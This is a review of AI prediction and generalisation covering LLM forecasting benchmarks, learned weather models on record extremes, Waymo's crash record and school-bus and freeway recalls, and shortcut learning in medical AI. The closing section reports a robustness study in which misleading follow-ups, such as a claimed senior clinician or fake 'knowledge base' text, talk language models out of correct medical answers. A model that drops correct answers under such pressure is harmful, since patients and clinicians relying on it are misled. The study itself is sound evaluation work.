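The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Overstating or understating the true chance worsens the average score. For example, if the true chance is 80 per cent, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.16 on average, while forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 both average 0.20.

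A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. People can take a calibrated forecast at face value, but it may still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. An equally well calibrated forecaster who says "90 per cent" on a quarter of days and "10 per cent" on the rest does help, and scores 0.09.

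### Language models against expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a continuously updated test that uses only questions still open when a system submits its forecasts. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software generates the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and so on. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. Early models did worse than this group, and in October 2025 the best one, GPT-4.5, still had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

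By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks a system from Cassi AI first among the AI entries. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several language models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41 per cent of the time.

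Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest, but the objection is sound. The AI systems answered different questions from the human forecasters, so the institute has to estimate how the humans would have done on the AI systems' questions. It accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

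The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of the best bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well.

| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
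| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. However, the four highest individual scores all belonged to professionals, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he says they are now close.

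#### Copying the market

ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price with each market question. This price is already a good forecast, so a system could do well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore compared the entrants with the price itself. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August, 442 scored worse than the price. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so. A tie between them on market questions may therefore mean only that neither adds much to the information already in the price.

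Questions generated from databases have no such price, and AI does better on them. It matched the superforecasters in May 2026, and by July, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that these questions suit machines, because answering them well depends on looking up a lot of data and working out how often something usually happens. Some also have little practical relevance. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives the example of questions about professional chess players' ratings.

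These systems retrieve many documents, but none contains the answer, so they have to turn incomplete evidence into a probability. Doing this well does not require knowing what causes what, as the earlier example of the pill showed. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026), the writer Scott Alexander considers AI equal to top human forecasters on traditional questions but lists conditional ones as a remaining challenge, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Events can check such forecasts only in part, because nobody will find out what would have happened if the election had gone the other way.

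### Weather models trained on decades of records

Weather provides far more forecasts to check than politics does. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations of motion for them in short time steps. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, which predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state, then uses that prediction as the next input. Most learned models are trained on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Researchers usually test them on years after those in the training data.

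On ordinary days, learned models now forecast the weather better than conventional numerical models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies and cites two results from Google. GraphCast beat HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts instead of one, beat the Centre's own set of forecasts on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures.

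This success surprised many experts, since an earlier estimate was that good data-driven forecasts would need about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow rapidly and spread to larger scales (the butterfly effect). Learned models do not reproduce this growth, because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the usual effect of those motions on large-scale weather without the errors of simulating them.

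The 24-hour-step version of Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model, gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour-step version behaved more like the real atmosphere but gave useful forecasts for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a network to work out the weather up to 6.5 days in the past, although running the physical equations backwards makes small errors grow rapidly. As with the network that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, representing the physics less faithfully gave better predictions in ordinary conditions.

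### Cyclones missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can forecast a stronger storm than any in its training data. They removed the strong storms from the data and retrained FourCastNet, an early learned model that took relatively little computing power to train. Low air pressure at the centre of a cyclone indicates a strong storm, so they discarded every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained a control version with just as much data removed but the strong storms kept.

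The researchers tested the models on 20 cyclones in Category 5, the highest category, with pressures below 970 hPa. The full and control versions forecast these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, forecast pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

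Its scores for global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms were about the same as the full version's, so those scores alone would not have revealed a problem.

The model could apply some of what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, which takes more than retrieving local weather. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the model still forecast that storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics, which remained in all the training sets, did not help the model forecast strong cyclones. Those storms get their energy differently and have a different relationship between wind and pressure.

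The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was a natural version of the same test. It was about twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast forecast it up to eight days ahead. Messori and colleagues cite the explanation that similar events had occurred elsewhere. Rain that sets a record for one city may therefore still resemble events in a global training set.

### Record heat, cold and wind

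Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three learned models on real record-breaking weather. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond anything in the 1979 to 2017 training data for that place and calendar month. For 2020, they found 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind over land.

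GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES overall, and all three learned models forecast wind better. For record-breaking events, however, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time (the interval between a forecast and the weather it describes). The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

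An average can hide such errors. The 2020 test covered 244,450 places on land at 732 times, or about 179 million cases, and record heat accounted for roughly one case in 1,100. If a model's squared error on those cases rose from average to four times the average, its overall squared error would rise by less than 0.3 per cent. Averages can also hide errors on storms that take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall but worse when a storm turned suddenly.

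#### Are single-number forecasts a fair test?

Critics of this study argue that it penalised the learned models for the kind of forecast they make. The three models give a single number and are trained mostly to reduce squared or similar errors, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 70 per cent chance of being 38 °C and a 30 per cent chance of being 43 °C, and the local record is 41 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 39.5 °C. If the high reached 43 °C, a model that gave this forecast would appear to have missed the record, although 39.5 °C is consistent with a 30 per cent chance of one.

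Looking only at days when records were broken also favours any model that predicts extremes too often. A forecaster who predicted 43 °C every day would be exactly right on the day it reached 43 °C. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and tested the models on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES still performed better.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted each single-value forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts. They then scored the forecasts for all days, with extra weight on extremes. By this measure, GraphCast beat HRES on all types of record at all lead times. But they calculated the probabilities from the same year of data they used for scoring, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain,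 not how well they would serve someone who used them as issued.

Learned models that produce probabilities themselves provide more direct evidence. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24 per cent lower than the physics-based set's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent lower. Calibration differed even more. About 48 per cent more records occurred than the physics-based probabilities implied, while the number implied by WeatherNext 2's probabilities was within about 3 per cent of the actual number.

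Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. For WeatherNext 2, the share was 9 to 17 per cent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based forecasts' share to between 9 and 16 per cent, but it also made them predict too many records.

The result depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The learned models lost much of their lead, and sometimes fell behind, when checked against ERA5. They were ahead again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, though about half of the station records were hotter than anything the learned models had forecast.

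On balance, Zhang and colleagues' finding for heat seems to reflect the type of forecast more than a fixed limit on what learned models can predict. This does not show that these models can forecast an event with no precedent anywhere. A local heat record may resemble hotter days elsewhere, whereas Sun and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from their training data. Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year and suggest more experiments that remove extreme events from training.

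An evacuation order may depend on both where a cyclone will be and how strong its winds will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, the newer model behind WeatherNext 2, located storms better than the physics-based set of forecasts did for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they scored from 2025. But FGN still underestimated the peak winds, and the physics-based forecasts were closer.

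### From forecasts to warnings

The best model for a warning also depends on how the cost of protection compares with the damage. Messori and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of HRES with the European Centre's own learned model, AIFS. HRES caught more extremes, so it was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the damage, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection is expensive. Two users could therefore reasonably choose different models on the same evidence, and an average error would not help either of them choose.

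Forecasters can also combine the two approaches. In one common type of hybrid, a learned model predicts the large-scale weather and a physics-based model works out the local detail. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physics-based model gave useful forecasts of extreme rainfall 8.5 days ahead when it took its surrounding conditions from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, compared with 3 days when it took them from another physics-based model. In the other common type, a learned program corrects a physics-based model's output. Messori and colleagues found that hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements in forecasting extreme weather, though they too can do worse in unusual conditions.

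Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physics-based models alongside learned ones. Their three learned models tended to go wrong on the same records, perhaps because they had trained on the same data. If a forecasting centre used one learned model to check another, both could therefore miss the same heatwave.

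## The record of driverless cars on public roads

A driverless car has to act on its own predictions within a fraction of a second, whereas a weather forecaster can compare several models before issuing a warning. Most of the public evidence on these cars concerns Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas. Its competitors do not publish how far their cars drive without a human driver, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

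### What does the driving

A Waymo car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Neural networks trained on recorded driving identify the objects around the car, predict where they will go and help choose the car's path. Other parts of the system do not come from training. Maps prepared in advance mark lanes and traffic lights, engineers add features such as one that avoids holding up buses, and the company decides on which roads and in what weather the cars may operate. When a situation is unclear, the car can also request information or advice from a remote worker.

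A good safety record is therefore evidence about the whole system, not about what the neural networks could do alone. Likewise, a failure may begin with a rule, a map or a person assisting the car remotely.

### Crashes per mile

The main independent study is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the researchers started with the crash reports that companies sent to the US government from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened, which left 736 crashes.

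Companies had to report even minor scrapes that most drivers would not report, so the researchers then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They included crashes that set off an airbag but excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Of all the crashes, 22 per cent qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

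Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 60 and 76 per cent, allowing for chance alone. The researchers' judgement could matter more. If they had classed twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, the reduction would have been 37 per cent. But police records leave out the roughly half of all crashes that people don't report, so the study may well understate Waymo's advantage.

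Waymo's own figures are newer and cover many more miles. Its safety page, in a version with data to December 2025, reports 0.71 injury crashes per million miles over 170.7 million driverless miles, compared with 3.90 for human drivers. By the end of March 2026, Waymo (2026) had counted 47 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 94 per cent, which implies about three such crashes instead of 50. In September, the company put the total at 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

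The institute and the company agree closely on injury crashes overall (81 and 82 per cent fewer), although both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Their results for individual cities differ much more:

| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
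| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 64% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 80% fewer |

The two columns count different kinds of crash, so their figures can differ, and the institute had data on few miles driven in Austin. Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where its cars had 10 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 262. It is smallest for rear-end crashes, where Waymo's cars had 57 and human drivers would have had 102. Drivers at a junction have to predict what several other people will do, and no recording matches the exact combination they face. The junction figures are therefore good evidence that the system generalises, at least within familiar kinds of situation.

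### How the human rate is built

The human crash rate needs several adjustments before it can be compared with Waymo's. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.65 instead of 3.90, and Waymo's reduction would be 73 per cent instead of 82. The company makes no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries and still finds reductions of 83 and 92 per cent, so the correction does not explain Waymo's lower crash rates.

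Busy districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so Waymo also weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. This weighting is sensible, but it makes each city's result depend on a model of how risky its streets are. In San Francisco, the weighted human rate is 7.47 injury crashes per million miles, nearly four times the rate in Phoenix.

Another problem is that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California are without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A car with a human driver always has somebody in it who could be hurt. Empty cars must therefore account for some of the reduction in injuries, but they cannot explain why Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

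The human rate also includes crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right standard for estimating how many injuries Waymo prevents by replacing ordinary drivers, but comparing Waymo with it does not show that a Waymo car drives better than a sober and attentive person.

The human crash rate used for comparison with Waymo leaves out freeways, and crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Both omissions matter for the failures described below. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US vehicle safety regulator. That collision counts towards the crash rate, but a car that drives past a stopped school bus while children are crossing the road doesn't affect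 the rate unless it hits someone.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in Texas, as in other US states, must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October, after seeing media coverage of the incident.

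NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of why some of its cars did not stay stopped for school buses. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted the intentions of other road users. As a result, some stopped cars classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo found no sign of this behaviour before that release.

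Austin produced the most evidence because its school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district's head of transport told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, stopping and then driving on. On 5 November, Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In a letter now in NHTSA's investigation file, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it drove past the bus. Some of the cars in the five later violations may not yet have received the fix, because Waymo installed it in stages and finished on 17 November.

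The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's recalls are formal notices of a defect, and the cars usually stay in service and receive new software.

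Before the fix, Waymo's cars were probably worse than people at stopping for school buses. Waymo had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin by the end of 2025, so its 19 violations amount to at least 1.8 per million miles. All drivers together illegally pass the district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year. To match Waymo's rate, they would have to drive at most about 4 billion miles a year, and in a city of about a million people they probably drive more. A fairer comparison would count violations per stopped bus that each group encountered.

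The district also helped Waymo collect data on its buses, but the violations continued. By late January 2026 the district had recorded 23 violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of these cases in detail. The board investigates accidents but does not regulate. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It asked a remote worker in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting.

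On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's document, which describes "a large number of reported incidents", most of them after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

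Neither statement shows how well the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and the later period is much longer. If the monthly rate of violations had halved and the later period contained six months of school, 60 per cent of the violations would still have come after the fix. Waymo's reply concerns citations, which require somebody to record a violation and issue a ticket, and schools were closed for part of the time since March. But the later incidents show that the fix did not eliminate the behaviour.

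### Floods, closed lanes and dark traffic lights

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down instead of stopping and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May as a result, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As a temporary fix, it changed its maps and weather limits to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

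In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed freeway lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, installed software meant to correct both faults and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

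The problem returned in the autumn, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass police vehicles that were weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways nationwide and filed another recall, this time of all 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

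A second recall filed on the same day concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), one car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. A human driver would normally assume that the directions still applied if a passing van hid the officer. A world model should allow a car to do the same, though the article does not explain what went wrong in the software.

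In the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars had a suitable rule for dark traffic lights but relied too heavily on remote staff. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and later reported that they had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and cars stood still in already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service in the city.

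### The pedestrian in Tempe

The clearest official finding about a missing category comes from an older crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each switch, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would enter the car's lane.

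Uber's system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians outside crossings. The error resembles that of a system that recognises stop signs by the street corners around them, except that here engineers had built in the link between people and crossings. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The crash shows how dangerous badly chosen categories can be, but it is poor evidence about Waymo's cars eight years later, which seldom injure pedestrians.

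### Missing concepts or ordinary defects

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that the cars do well in normal conditions and badly when something unexpected happens. He writes that driving is social as well as rule-based, and that engineers will have to solve its unusual situations one at a time, "recall by recall". Cummings similarly criticizes systems that need new data for each new condition.

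The closed lanes are the best evidence for this view. A ramp sign, a row of cones and a line of weaving police cars look nothing alike, but all mean that a driver should go no further. A system with a general concept of a closed road should respond to all three. Waymo's cars failed with each of them within eight months, and the lane incidents resumed about three months after a fix meant to improve recognition. However, some of the cars may have recognised the closure and given it too little weight, since the June recall lists wrong priorities as well as recognition failures.

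The school bus violations fit the other reading better, at least at first. The fault appeared after a software update, as faults do in ordinary programs, and came from a conflict between two reasonable aims. A human error caused the violation of 12 January. People also pass school buses and drive into floods, and Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Cummings forecast in 2021 that machine learning would not manage even simple alternative plans. That forecast now looks wrong too, if the learned parts of the system are what produce such plans.

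Both readings can be true, because a car can prevent most ordinary crashes and still lack a concept it seldom needs. Engineers could test for a missing concept much as researchers do with altered exam questions. After fixing the car's response to cones, they could close a test track with barriers, parked trucks or a person waving a flag, using only obstacles that played no part in developing the fix. If the car stopped for all of them, it would have learned something more general than cones. The recall reports don't describe a test like this.

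Cars in a fleet are also more likely than human drivers to make the same mistake. When one person makes a mistake at a row of cones, the next driver is only slightly more likely to repeat it, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May because they shared the same software. If a company expands its fleet without correcting such a flaw, the mistake will happen more often. Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car within days once it has a remedy that works. Its immediate remedy for floods and freeways was to keep the cars away, which helps when staff can identify the dangerous roads in advance but not when an officer starts directing traffic at an ordinary junction.

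## Medicine: from exam scores to trials with patients

Unlike a driverless car, most medical AI only advises a doctor, nurse or patient, who then decides what to do, so a model can give excellent answers without affecting anyone's health. Researchers have tested medical AI on stored scans and records, on exam questions, with people playing patients and in working clinics. Only the tests in clinics show whether patients do better, but the others can show more about what a model has learned.

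### X-rays that gave away their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. The groups had taken their X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another. A network could therefore label every X-ray correctly by recognising which collection it came from, without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

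DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to see whether this had happened. Their 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from a single US hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

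Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the left/right body markers, whose style differed between the two collections. The researchers tested the markers' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million, a bigger change than almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches produced. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds.

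The networks did detect some real signs of the disease, however. When the researchers trained another type of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the markers but also clouded the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the original networks' performance.

Testing at a second hospital does not catch every shortcut. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at any hospital, so if more men than women were infected everywhere, it could use sex to predict infection at both hospitals. Better data collection removes some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. But DeGrave and colleagues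 also trained networks on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, and those networks did badly elsewhere too.

### A sepsis warning that followed the doctors

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save the patient's life. More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. This first version was a fairly simple statistical formula, not a neural network, but Epic had still fitted it to past records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

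*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the study found 63 per cent. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. In only 183 of the cases it caught had doctors not given antibiotics in time.

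In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains the gap. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the start of each case to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which patients doctors would recognise as having sepsis, and when. It also used antibiotics as an input. Antibiotic orders predict a sepsis diagnosis very well, but a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection.

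The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which predictions are counted. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model's accuracy was 87 per cent when predictions from every stage of the hospital stay were included. The 2021 study had left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. A score that follows doctors' behaviour can be accurate but no use for changing it, which is a practical example of the gap between observation and intervention.

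Epic's second version, released in 2022, does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past records. On the same measure, the new version scored 82 to 92 per cent, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the old one. It still scored 80 to 90 per cent when the study counted only predictions made before doctors' first orders for sepsis, so its accuracy did not depend solely on those orders.

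Even so, when the alert was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that share was 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

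### Altered exam questions

Language models now pass medical exams with high scores. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 on 793 questions from Japan's national exam. The models answered 95.6 to 97.2 per cent correctly. Memory could explain much of such a score, so researchers have altered medical questions, much as they altered school arithmetic problems.

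Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse on these than on the original versions. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, fell from 93 to 84 per cent and from 96 to 79 per cent respectively. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

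Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should not be affected because the medicine has not changed, but the altered question sets a different task. A student can answer the original question by picking the familiar right answer without considering the others, but must reject every remaining option in the altered one. Exams also train people to choose the best option available, even if it is imperfect. The researchers did not test any doctors, so nobody knows how much of the drop is peculiar to language models. The reasoning models' scores fell less, which suggests that part of the problem was answering too quickly.

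#### Misleading information

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, tried to talk models out of right answers. They used all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set and added misleading material either to the question or in a follow-up message after the model had answered. These are the percentages of right answers for three of the five models:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma 27B |
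|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 91.2 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Wrong answer suggested in the question (average) | 89.3 | 92.1 | 78.8 |
| Follow-up: a senior clinician prefers a wrong answer | 54.0 | 92.0 | 75.3 |
| Follow-up: misleading text from a "knowledge base" | 13.5 | 47.8 | 27.6 |

Claude ran without its reasoning mode. MedGemma is Google's open medical model, here in a version with 27 billion weights.

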